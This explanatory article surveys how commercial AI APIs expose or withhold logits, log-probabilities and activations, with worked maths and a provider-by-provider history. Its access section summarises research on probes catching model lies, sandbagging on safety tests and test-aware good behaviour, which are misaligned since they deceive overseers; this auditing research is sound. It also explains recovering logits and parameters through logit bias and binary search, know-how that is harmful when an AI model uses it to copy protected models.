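# Access to logits, log-probabilities and activations through commercial AI model APIs

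## What a language model computes and what an API can return

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. The software around it picks one piece, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Most people and companies reach the strongest models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send a prompt to the developer's servers and get a reply.

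An API's reply is mostly text. The model computes hundreds of thousands of numbers to produce each word, and the developer can return some of them or none. Auditors and safety researchers want these numbers because they contain information about the model that the text doesn't. Developers hesitate to share them because they can also help a competitor copy the model. The dispute is about closed models, whose developers keep the parameters (the learned numbers, also called weights) private. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and compute the other numbers themselves.

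### From prompt to next token

A model works on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of them: about 262,000 entries in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of open-weight models. A lookup table turns each token of the prompt into a vector, and that vector then passes through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the passage as a running sum. At each position in the text, layer $\ell$ takes the vector $h_{\ell-1}$ from the layer before and adds two things to it:

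$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feedforward}_\ell$$

The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward part transforms what is already at the current position. An activation is any vector the model computes internally while processing a token, and the hidden size $d$ is the number of entries in the activation that one layer passes to the next. The biggest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on another open-weight family, has 61 layers and a hidden size of 7,168, so one such vector per layer comes to about 437,000 numbers for every token.

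After the last layer (and usually a rescaling step) the model multiplies the final activation $h$ by its output matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Papers also call $W$ the unembedding, the embedding projection or the softmax matrix. The result is a list of logits,

$$z = Wh,$$

one raw score for each possible next token. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, list the dimensions for many open-weight models. For gpt-oss-20b, released by OpenAI, the vocabulary has 201,088 entries and the hidden size is 2,880, so the output matrix holds about 579 million weights, and a mere 2,880 numbers determine all 201,088 logits.

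Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The log-probability (logprob) of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability:

$$\ln p_i = z_i - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The serving software then draws a token at random with these probabilities, or takes the most likely one. Before the softmax, the software divides every logit by a setting called temperature. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the likely tokens, and one above 1 spreads it more evenly. The model then repeats the whole computation with the new token added to the end of the text. Models that can "think" before they answer, such as Gemma 4, generate every token of their reasoning trace through these same steps.

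### A four-token example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and gives them logits of 5, 4, 2 and 0 after the words "The sky is". The exponentials of these logits are about 148.4, 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 211.4. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives the probabilities.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Logit with +3 on "grey" | Probability with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
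| blue | 5 | 0.702 | -0.35 | 5 | 0.421 |
| clear | 4 | 0.258 | -1.35 | 4 | 0.155 |
| grey | 2 | 0.035 | -3.35 | 5 | 0.421 |
| green | 0 | 0.005 | -5.35 | 0 | 0.003 |

A log-probability (logprob) of 0 means certainty, and anything less likely has a negative value. Logprobs add where probabilities multiply, so, as OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains, the sum over a sequence is the log-probability of the whole sequence. Ten tokens at -0.35 each sum to -3.5, or about a 3% chance of those ten in a row. The same guide warns against reading too much into logprobs, since a high probability for the token "True" measures how strongly the model favours that answer, which may still be wrong.

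Now add 100 to every logit, making them 105, 104, 102 and 100. Nothing happens to the probabilities. For any constant $c$,

$$\frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_i}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_i,$$

so only the differences between logits matter. In the table, "blue" leads "clear" by exactly 1 in logits and by exactly 1 in logprobs. Someone who has every logprob therefore has every logit too, except for one unknown constant shared by all of them. Kadav and colleagues use the same symmetry on the output matrix itself: subtracting one vector from every row leaves the predictions of an ordinary model exactly as they were, which means that no quantity of output probabilities can ever settle that part of the matrix.

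A logit bias is a number that the user asks the API to add to one chosen token's logit before the softmax. Because it shifts only that token's logit, it changes the probabilities. A bias of +3 raises the logit of "grey" from 2 to 5, the same as "blue", and gives both tokens a probability of about 0.421. This multiplies the odds of "grey" against any other token by $e^3$, about 20. The other tokens keep the same proportions to each other, so "blue" is still 2.7 times as likely as "clear".

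### The rungs of access

An API can expose different amounts of this computation. From least to most, the levels of access are text, the chosen token's log-probability, the top-k log-probabilities, the full distribution, reading activations, changing activations, gradients and weights. Policy papers usually use three broader categories, black-box, grey-box and white-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats each category as including the one below it.

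With text alone, a researcher can search for prompts that draw out dangerous help or get past a model's refusals, which reading the developer's documentation would not allow. For some audits, text is nearly enough. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each could see. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Access to the classifier's internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large. This is expected, because the gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs.

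If the API also returns the log-probability of each chosen token, a researcher can calculate how likely a particular reply was. Text alone isn't enough to estimate this for long replies, because a reply of several hundred tokens will almost never occur twice, so its frequency can't be counted. A single score can also help expose tampering. In another of Goyal and colleagues' tasks, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and auditors tried to detect this. The auditors were scored by AUROC, the chance that an auditor ranks a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors that had only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50 however much data they had, and adding the raw score raised this by 0.08 on average. These were toy classifiers with five inputs, so the size of the gain probably won't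 carry over to language models.

Top-k log-probabilities cover the k most likely tokens at a position, including those the model did not produce. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a model classifies the headline "Tennis Champion Showcases Hidden Talents in Symphony Orchestra Debut" and gives "Art" 97.23% and the runner-up, "Sports", 1.39%. When a model refuses a request, a safety researcher can check how close in probability the first word of a compliant answer was. The individual probabilities of tokens ranked below k stay hidden. With k = 2 in the toy example, a user can work out that "grey" and "green" share about 0.04, but not how it is split between them. A logit bias loosens this limit, since a bias of +3 on "grey" would move it into the top two.

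The full distribution removes the limit. It gives the exact probability of any token, however rare, so a researcher can track a one-in-a-million opening word that sampling would almost never turn up. It also allows an exact comparison of two models' predictions $p$ and $q$ at the same point in a text, commonly through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \,(\ln p_i - \ln q_i),$$

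which is 0 when the two agree completely. Between the unbiased and biased columns of the table it is about 0.41. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, Kadav and colleagues measured an average of 1.23 per token between the original and a copy whose output matrix they had crudely rounded to four bits per weight, so a change that a developer might make to save money can move a model's predictions a long way. APIs rarely return full distributions. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, suppose that the main reason is the cost of sending so much data, with fear of abuse perhaps a second.

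Activations, unlike logits and log-probabilities, let a researcher examine the computation that leads to a model's output. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. In its simplest form, it computes $w \cdot h + b$ and flags high results. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes earlier work in which a linear probe trained on simple factual statements also detected concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety tests.

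Activations seem to hold information that the text lacks, but a probe reliably finds only what resembles its training examples. Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on four open-weight language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. They counted a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. The activation nearest the output added 0.13 AUROC on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 100 transcripts and that one layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 of an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no activations. With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, they did best with log-probabilities and somewhat worse when activations were added. Other comparisons are also mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026)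 lists several studies in which probes matched or beat monitors that read only text, and one in which access to internals gave an automated auditor no measurable help.

A researcher who can also change activations can test causes. The usual method is steering, which adds a chosen vector $v$ to an activation at some strength $\alpha$,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

and lets the rest of the computation run on. One use concerns models that behave well because they register that they are under test. Steering can raise or lower how often a model mentions being tested, and its safety-related behaviour shifts as well, so it is tempting to conclude that awareness of the test was behind the good behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out the gap in this inference: the steering vector may overlap with whatever drives refusal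 directly. Its own intervention on individual neurons partly restored the refusal rate while still suppressing talk of being tested, which suggests that the overlap is real. Nor is steering necessarily invisible to the model. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report injected vectors, and the best caught 95.5% of them with no false alarms.

Gradients are rates of change. They give how much one chosen output would move for a tiny change in each number that fed into it. At the logits the calculation is short:

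$$\frac{\partial \ln p_i}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_i & \text{if } j = i \\ -p_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For "blue" in the toy example, the rates are 0.298 for its own logit and -0.258, -0.035 and -0.005 for the other three. Carrying the calculation backwards through the layers gives a rate for every activation, every weight and every input token. A researcher can use these rates to estimate which training examples pushed a model towards bad behaviour, provided the developer also shares the training examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) found small subsets of data that contributed disproportionately to the bad behaviour, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also used gradients to find examples that raised or lowered misalignment, but did not convincingly explain what made those examples influential.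 Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) stress in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that gradients can also guide automated attacks towards inputs that make the model fail.

Holding the weights gives the most access. The holder can keep a fixed copy, retrain it by any method and let others repeat an experiment after the developer has changed or retired the served version. Casper and colleagues particularly emphasize fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, as a way to find harmful abilities that don't appear in normal use. Fine-tuning doesn't always require holding the weights, because a developer can accept a customer's data through an API and fine-tune the model on its own machines. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes that service as grey-box access, along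 with logits, log-probabilities and a limited view of activations. It reserves "white-box" for access that also lets evaluators change activations, obtain gradients and set their own training objective. In principle, an API could offer even these capabilities while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

White-box access, in the broad sense used here, means being able to inspect a model's activations, gradients or weights as well as its outputs. Structured access, proposed in Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) as an alternative to open release, lets outsiders use or study a model through a controlled interface without receiving its weights. Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters or architecture from its answers to queries. It is feasible partly because relatively few activation entries determine a much larger number of logits. Distillation means training one model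 to imitate another's outputs. Text is enough for this, but log-probabilities give more information.

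## OpenAI: log-probabilities offered, restricted and dropped from the flagship

OpenAI's first commercial API, released in 2020 for GPT-3, let customers request log-probabilities along with the text. The company has since added limits and lifted some of them. In September 2026 it released a flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, that returns no log-probabilities under any setting, although some of OpenAI's cheaper models still do.

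### Scoring text with GPT-3

GPT-3 continued the text a customer sent. The API's logprobs parameter returned the log-probability of each generated token, along with those of up to five of the most likely tokens at that position. A user posted an output in this older format in *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The model's answer began with "I", which had a log-probability of -0.345, or a probability of 71%. The other four tokens listed were "My" (6%), "The" (3%), "Open" (2%) and "G" (1%). Together, the five account for about 84% of the probability.

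Another parameter, echo, returned the prompt along with the continuation. With both parameters on, the API also scored the prompt, so customers could get log-probabilities for any text, not just the model's own output. Researchers could test a model on a multiple-choice question by appending each possible answer in turn, adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and seeing which total was highest. The same method can help show whether a document was in a model's training data, because memorized text tends to get unusually high scores.

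In 2023 OpenAI began refusing requests that combined the two parameters. A customer could still score a text by sending its first few tokens, asking for one more, looking up the real next token in the returned list, and repeating this to the end. This method takes 500 requests for a 500-token text instead of one. It also gives no score for a real token that is not among the few most likely, so a single rare word can make the text's total score impossible to calculate.

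### The chat API and the change to logit bias

Chat Completions, OpenAI's interface for chat models, at first returned only text. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates the addition of log-probabilities to 15 December 2023. They cover only the tokens of the reply, so customers cannot use them to score their own text, as they could with echo. The workaround is also harder in Chat Completions because a chat prompt is a series of complete messages, whereas the older interface let a customer stop the text anywhere and have the model continue from that point.

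At first, customers could see at most five alternatives per position. The limit is now 20, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page. The increase probably came early, since a GPT-3.5 Turbo output from early 2024 in the forum thread lists at least seven.

For a while the limit hardly mattered, because customers could get around it with logit bias. The API added the bias before it drew up the list of likeliest tokens, so a large enough bias pushed any chosen token onto the list. The customer could then undo the effect with arithmetic. If a token has probability $p$ and a bias of $b$ raises it to $p'$, then

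$$p = \frac{p'}{p' + e^b (1 - p')}.$$

In the four-token example, a bias of +3 raised the probability of "grey" to 0.421. Putting 0.421 and 3 into the formula gives 0.035, the token's original probability. A customer could repeat this for other tokens to recover as much of the full distribution as they were willing to pay for.

In March 2024, OpenAI stopped logit bias from altering the returned list of log-probabilities, after researchers had used this effect to recover part of a commercial model's parameters. The bias still affects which token the API picks. OpenAI did not announce the change in its changelog, where both entries for that month concern the Assistants API, a separate product.

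OpenAI currently allows a bias between -100 and 100 for each token. A bias of 100 multiplies a token's odds by about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$, so the extremes effectively ban or force a token.

Even without log-probabilities, logit bias can leak the same information more slowly. At a temperature of 0, the API always picks the most likely token. In the example, "blue" has a logit of 5 and "green" a logit of 0. A bias of 4.9 on "green" still produces "blue", and a bias of 5.1 produces "green", so the gap must be about 5. Someone who starts with the range from 0 to 100 and halves it with each request can find the gap to within 0.001 in 17 requests. The 2024 change therefore made this measurement take more requests but did not prevent it, at least on models that accept both a bias and a temperature of 0. OpenAI warns that newer reasoning models may not support every parameter.

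### How exact the numbers are

The log-probabilities have also become coarser. The forum thread compares recent outputs from two models on what looks like the same kind of task, choosing between "good", "neutral" and "bad". GPT-3.5 Turbo gave values such as -4.532695 and -5.3673315. The newer output, which the user presents as typical of models like GPT-4.1, has values within about a millionth of -13.75, -17.5, -19.75 and -19.875, all multiples of 0.125.

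The user who posted them suspected either the model's number format or deliberate obscuring of the real values. Ordinary rounding seems enough to explain them. Many AI systems compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, and between 16 and 32 its numbers are exactly 0.125 apart. Logits of about that size would produce this pattern without any intent to hide the real values. Whatever the cause, a step of 0.125 in log-probability corresponds to a 13% difference in probability, so two tokens whose true probabilities differ by less than that can appear equally likely.

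The same user believes that OpenAI removes special tokens from the list, such as the marker that ends a reply, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If this is right, the ratios between the visible tokens are still correct, but their probabilities are too high. For example, if the end marker had a 20% chance and a word had 40%, removing the marker would make the word appear to have 50%. The user offered no measurements to support the claim, and the rescaling would matter mostly where the model might have stopped or called a tool.

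### Reasoning models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which it had trained to work through a problem before answering. Customers can't read this reasoning. They can get at most an encrypted copy to send back with a later request. OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes this option for the Responses API, the company's newer interface.

These models also returned no log-probabilities, even for the visible answer. In another forum thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user reports that this was true of every reasoning model, starting with o1-preview. GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, did not return them either. The original poster had been using log-probabilities to judge how far to trust answers drawn from a set of documents, and had to stop when switching from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. According to a reply, even the non-reasoning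 chat version of GPT-5 lacked them.

GPT-5.1, released on 13 November 2025, partly reversed this. Reasoning models have a "reasoning effort" setting that controls how much they reason before answering, and the lowest level on GPT-5 was "minimal". GPT-5.1 added "none" and made it the default, and at that level the API returned log-probabilities again. OpenAI's release note doesn't mention their return, and customers seem to have discovered it by trying. At any other level, the API is supposed to reject requests for log-probabilities with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", which a user quotes in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*.

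### Faults in early 2026

A customer started that thread because requests for log-probabilities from GPT-5.2, which had worked until a few days earlier, were failing. Another user then tested four models through the Responses API. On GPT-5.1, a request for five alternatives per token succeeded. On GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, the API returned the chosen token's log-probability and one alternative, but requests for two or more alternatives produced a server error. Log-probabilities in this interface also need two settings, one to include them in the reply and one for the number of alternatives. Customers who set only the number got a normal reply with no log-probabilities and no warning.

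These failures look like bugs rather than a decision to withdraw the feature. A refusal has its own error message, but these customers got a generic one that suggested retrying. GPT-5.4 also later began returning 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini was still failing on the same request. The difference may not matter much to a researcher, since an experiment that depends on a list of alternatives stops either way.

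Another fault affected structured outputs, a feature that forces the reply to follow a format the customer has defined. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user describes sending GPT-5.1 the prompt "Hello!" twice. The API returned nine log-probabilities when no format was required, but an empty list when one was. GPT-5.2 did the same, but GPT-4.1 returned log-probabilities in both cases.

This is awkward because the two features are most useful together. A customer who sorts messages into categories wants the reply to be one of the allowed labels, and also wants to know how strongly the model preferred it. The customer can instead drop the required format and ask in the prompt for a single word from a short list. A user in the thread on GPT-4.1 points out that the words need to be chosen carefully. If one label is a single token and another is split into several, comparing their first-token probabilities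 isn't fair, because the split label's first token could also be the start of another word.

### The GPT-6 series

GPT-5.6, released on 9 July 2026, still accepted effort "none", according to a user's notes in *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, does not accept it. In its release note, OpenAI lists this among the changes customers should plan for, and adds that the model supports neither log-probabilities nor custom temperature values. The model also doesn't support fine-tuning or the older interface that continues raw text, according to OpenAI's reference page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra customers therefore have only text access, as defined in the previous section.

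Across the series, OpenAI ties log-probabilities to reasoning effort. *Using GPT-6*, its guide for customers moving from older models, tells them to remove every log-probability parameter when effort is anything other than "none", which implies that the parameters still work at "none". The last column of the table is derived from this rule and the guide's list of models that have the "none" setting.

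| Model | Released in 2026 | Effort "none" | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | No | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | Yes | Only at "none" |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Yes | Only at "none" |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | Yes | Only at "none" |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | No | Probably not |

Whether a model offers log-probabilities doesn't depend simply on its price or strength. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week apart, and both cost $2 per million ordinary input tokens and $10 per million ordinary output tokens, but customers who upgrade to GPT-6.1 Sol lose access to log-probabilities.

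The current flagship is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, gives its release date as 17 November. The evidence on log-probabilities is indirect. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), an entry in a software directory, reports that the API rejects requests with effort set to "none". If the rule for GPT-6 still holds, the model returns no log-probabilities. TrustList's account of what the release changes for existing customers does not mention log-probabilities being restored.

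Without log-probabilities, a customer can still estimate how likely an answer is by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answer appears, but this is expensive for rare answers. If an answer has a probability of 1%, 2,500 replies give an estimate with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, and with 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer per reply, the estimate costs $125. On a model that returns log-probabilities, one short reply is enough if the answer is a single token among the 20 most likely. However, a log-probability taken after hidden reasoning depends on that particular stretch of reasoning, while counting averages over many.

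Some older models still provide log-probabilities for now. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions don't reason before answering, so the condition on reasoning effort doesn't affect them, and OpenAI lists no shutdown date for their current versions. But it plans to shut down GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 nano on 23 October 2026. Researchers who want log-probabilities from an OpenAI model have to use either an older model or a newer one with its reasoning switched off, and neither is the system that most customers of the flagship use.

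### The Decisions API

In October 2026 OpenAI released the Decisions API, which covers classification, one of the most common uses of log-probabilities. It takes text or images with a list of questions and returns typed answers, which have a fixed form that software can use directly. It runs on GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest GPT-6 model, which is priced at a hundredth of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released a test version on 6 October, describing it as ten times faster than the Responses API, and made it generally available on 22 October. One request can now contain 400 questions, up from 200.

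It is unclear whether an answer comes with any measure of confidence. OpenAI's announcements of the product mention none, and *Shared*, an OpenAI reference page for programmers, defines what a question can contain (text, images and structured data) but not what the product returns.

For users who only want a label, the Decisions API may well replace the old method of asking for one word and reading its log-probability. It also removes the need for structured outputs, which avoids the problem of the empty lists. Users who want to send doubtful cases to a human reviewer still need a confidence value, which GPT-6 Luna should be able to supply through the ordinary API because it accepts effort "none".

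Even if the Decisions API returns a confidence value, that would give much less information than a list of log-probabilities. A score for "yes" against "no" is one number per question, which is too little to compare two versions of a model token by token, for example. It also wouldn't provide any information about GPT-6 Astra, which is a different model.

### Stated reasons and guesses

OpenAI has given no reason for withholding log-probabilities from reasoning models. Its release note for GPT-6 Astra, its guide to the series and the API's error message all state the restriction without explaining it.

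Outsiders have guessed at the reason. One user in the thread on GPT-5 thought OpenAI had probably dropped log-probabilities because it was already running a parallel, "fake" softmax to produce ones that hid some of the model's real values. This explanation is weak because OpenAI had evidently not discarded the feature. GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities three months after GPT-5 came out without them.

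Fear of copying is a more natural suspicion, given what happened in 2024. It fits GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI has most reason to protect, but it fits the rule about effort less well. GPT-6 Luna presumably has the same weights whether it reasons or not, so withholding log-probabilities at "low" while returning 20 per token at "none" would do little to protect its parameters. The rule is compatible with three other explanations. OpenAI may want to prevent distillation, because the answers a model gives after reasoning are better and so more valuable to imitate. It may think that log-probabilities mislead customers once hidden reasoning has settled the answer. Or its software for serving reasoning models may make them inconvenient to return.

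On GPT-6 models, OpenAI withdraws the temperature setting under the same condition as log-probabilities, although setting the temperature reveals far less about a model's parameters than reading its log-probabilities does. This is slight evidence that OpenAI made a general decision to stop exposing the sampling step when a model reasons, and that protection against copying was at most part of the motive.

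## Google, Anthropic and the hosts of open-weight models

Google and xAI, like OpenAI, offered log-probabilities on earlier models but not on newer ones. Anthropic's Claude models return none. Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers routinely return log-probabilities, and one also returns some data from inside the model, though not activations.

### Google's on-and-off support

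Google sells access to its Gemini models through the Gemini API, which is simpler, and Vertex AI, which is part of its cloud platform for businesses. Google renamed Vertex AI to Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in 2026, according to LiteLLM's *VertexAI [Gemini]*, but most developers' posts use the old name. Google has added and removed access to log-probabilities separately on each service.

In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user wanted to know how far to trust particular entries in a long structured reply, but could find only the average log-probability of all its tokens. An average can hide a doubtful token. If 99 tokens have a log-probability of -0.01 and one has -3, the average is about -0.04, which corresponds to a probability of 96%, although the model gave that one token a probability of only 5%.

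The user then found a setting that made Gemini 1.5 Flash return a value for each token. After three requests, the API returned an error about the maximum number of requests with log-probabilities per day. Another user in the same thread posted a script for Vertex AI with a comment that it could generate log-probabilities once per day. A limit that low would prevent almost all ordinary use as well as the collection of enough data to copy a model.

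Google officially introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI on 16 July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) explains that customers could get the log-probability of each chosen token and of 1 to 20 alternatives. In its example, Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. The illustrative result gives "Neutral" a log-probability of -0.0214 (97.9%) and the runner-up, "Positive", -4.8219 (0.8%). An application could accept a label only above some threshold, such as 90%, or send a case to a human reviewer when the top two are close. The example requests log-probabilities while limiting the output to a fixed set of labels. GPT-5.1 later returned an empty list for the same combination.

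Dong also proposes averaging log-probabilities to score how well retrieved documents support an answer. In a test with an invented knowledge base, the average was highest when the model received the right documents. However, the average could also be high when the model copied a false statement from a document.

About three months later, around 24 October, Google's Gemini API began rejecting requests for log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 models. Users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported that the same code had worked the day before, and one looked for an announcement and found none. Gemini 2.0 Flash still returned log-probabilities, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro on Vertex AI. One user who had relied on the feature for almost a year described access moving back and forth between the two services.

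Vertex AI then began rejecting requests for log-probabilities from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the user who started the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* The platform had previously returned them for both models, so a new design in Gemini 3 evidently did not force the change. A second user wrote that Gemini 2.5 had also stopped returning them. That failure was probably temporary or limited to some customers, because J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, later described the feature as working perfectly on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

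J_Kvt asked whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug or a decision, and whether they would come back. The reply, in August 2026, was that this was "currently WAI" (working as intended) and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". The reply included no reason or future plans, and it leaves unclear what Gemini 4 returns.

Google came closest to giving a reason in an exchange about its newer Interactions API, which has no log-probability settings. LossFunctionary asked about the omission in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* and was told that Google had streamlined the interface by removing "candidates", so that developers would get the single best answer directly. Candidates are alternative complete replies to one prompt, and in the older interface each one contains its own log-probabilities, as Dong's code shows. Removing candidates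 therefore removed the log-probabilities' place in the interface. But a single reply also has log-probabilities, which Google could have put elsewhere, so the change doesn't fully explain why Google left them out.

OpenAI returns log-probabilities only when a model is not reasoning. Google's Vertex AI returned them for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, so reasoning was not a technical obstacle in Google's case.

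### Anthropic: accepted requests, empty fields

Anthropic lets customers use software written for OpenAI's API with Claude. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists how each OpenAI setting is handled. It marks the two log-probability settings and logit bias as "Ignored", and the log-probability field in the response as "Always empty". A customer who asks for log-probabilities therefore gets an ordinary reply without them and no warning. Google's equivalent service rejected such a request when Jiri_Podivin tried it with Gemini 2.0 Flash, as described in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*. An error is less convenient but safer, because a program that receives an empty field without warning may treat every answer as equally reliable.

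The Messages API, Anthropic's own interface, has more features than the compatibility service, but it almost certainly lacks log-probabilities and logit bias too. Anthropic refers customers to the Messages API for several features missing from the compatibility service, including prompt caching and summaries of Claude's reasoning, but not for these two. Bifrost, a gateway that translates requests between different companies' APIs, also drops all three settings when it sends a request to Anthropic.

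Anthropic does not seem to return log-probabilities for any Claude model. It lists exceptions by model for settings such as temperature and forced tool use, but none for log-probabilities. OpenAI, by contrast, returns them on some cheaper models. Anthropic gives no reason for the omission, but if it applies to every model, whether a model uses reasoning can't be the deciding factor.

Other restrictions make it harder to estimate the missing numbers. The method of raising a token's logit until the model picks it requires a logit bias setting, which Claude lacks. It also requires a temperature of 0, and Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1. The remaining method is to count how often an answer appears in many replies. The compatibility service returns only one reply per request, so a researcher must pay to process the prompt each time.

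For studying rare behaviour on these models, a setting called top-p is a more serious problem for counting than the extra cost. Top-p restricts sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a given total, which Anthropic fixes at 0.99. In the earlier four-token example, "blue", "clear" and "grey" have a combined probability of 0.995, so the sampler would never pick "green", although the model gives it a probability of 0.005. A researcher could pay for a million replies and still not learn whether that probability was 0.005 or zero. Anthropic also watermarks text from at least some models, which could distort the counts a little more if its method changes how often particular tokens appear.

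### xAI and DeepSeek

xAI, which develops the Grok models, used to return log-probabilities for up to eight tokens per position. In xAI's *Chat Completions*, the reference page for that interface, it states that Grok 4.20 and newer models don't support them and silently ignore the request. It also marks logit bias as unsupported, although the page still describes the range from -100 to 100 that OpenAI uses.

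The same page includes a field for the model's reasoning trace. If the newer models return that trace, preventing distillation doesn't fully explain xAI's policy, because reasoning text is valuable for training an imitator. xAI doesn't explain the change either.

DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights and also runs a commercial API, seems to have made log-probabilities more available. In the older documentation that Apidog's *DeepSeek API* reproduces, asking the company's reasoning model for log-probabilities caused an error. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, which covers the V4 models, lists the settings that have no effect while the model reasons, such as temperature, and log-probabilities are no longer on the list. Spring, a widely used set of software tools for Java, includes both log-probability settings among its options for DeepSeek's API, but not a logit bias. This evidence is indirect,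 but it suggests that V4 returns log-probabilities even when it reasons. DeepSeek also returns the full text of the reasoning.

### Hosts of open-weight models

A host runs open-weight models on its own servers and charges for their use. Customers can reach these models through services such as DeepInfra, Together AI, Fireworks AI and OpenRouter.

DeepInfra's *Log Probabilities* describes the company's two interfaces. The one modelled on OpenAI's returns up to 20 alternatives per token, and the other returns the log-probability of each generated token. The sample values for the second interface have a much finer resolution than those from GPT-4.1, which came in steps of 0.125. All four samples fit a 16-bit number format with eleven significant binary digits, which has steps of about 0.002 for values between 2 and 4.

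Together AI also returns up to 20 alternatives. It suggests that customers run a cheap model first and pass a request to a stronger one only when the cheap model's confidence falls below a threshold. In its email-sorting example, the model labels a typical message "work" with a confidence of about 0.99, while ambiguous messages often score between 0.5 and 0.7. The company warns that a confidence of 0.7 from one model family isn't equivalent to 0.7 from another, so a customer who changes models has to choose a new threshold.

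Fireworks AI has a lower default limit but offers more kinds of data. Its limit on alternatives is a setting of each deployment, meaning each running copy of a model, and the default is five. Fireworks AI's *Create Chat Completion* also describes several features that the closed developers lack or have withdrawn:

- The echo setting returns the prompt with its log-probabilities, a combination that OpenAI began refusing in 2023.
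- A related setting returns only the last N tokens of the prompt. This suits multiple-choice tests, where a researcher needs scores for the answer but not for the question.
- Logit bias works from -100 to 100.
- The API can report how many tokens were still eligible after filters such as top-p, and can identify them if there are no more than 1,000. A researcher can then tell a token that the filter excluded from one that was merely unlucky.

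Fireworks serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. It doesn't let customers switch off these models' reasoning, but it places no reasoning-related condition on log-probabilities. The restriction on OpenAI's closed models therefore looks like a choice about those models or the software that serves them, rather than a necessary consequence of reasoning.

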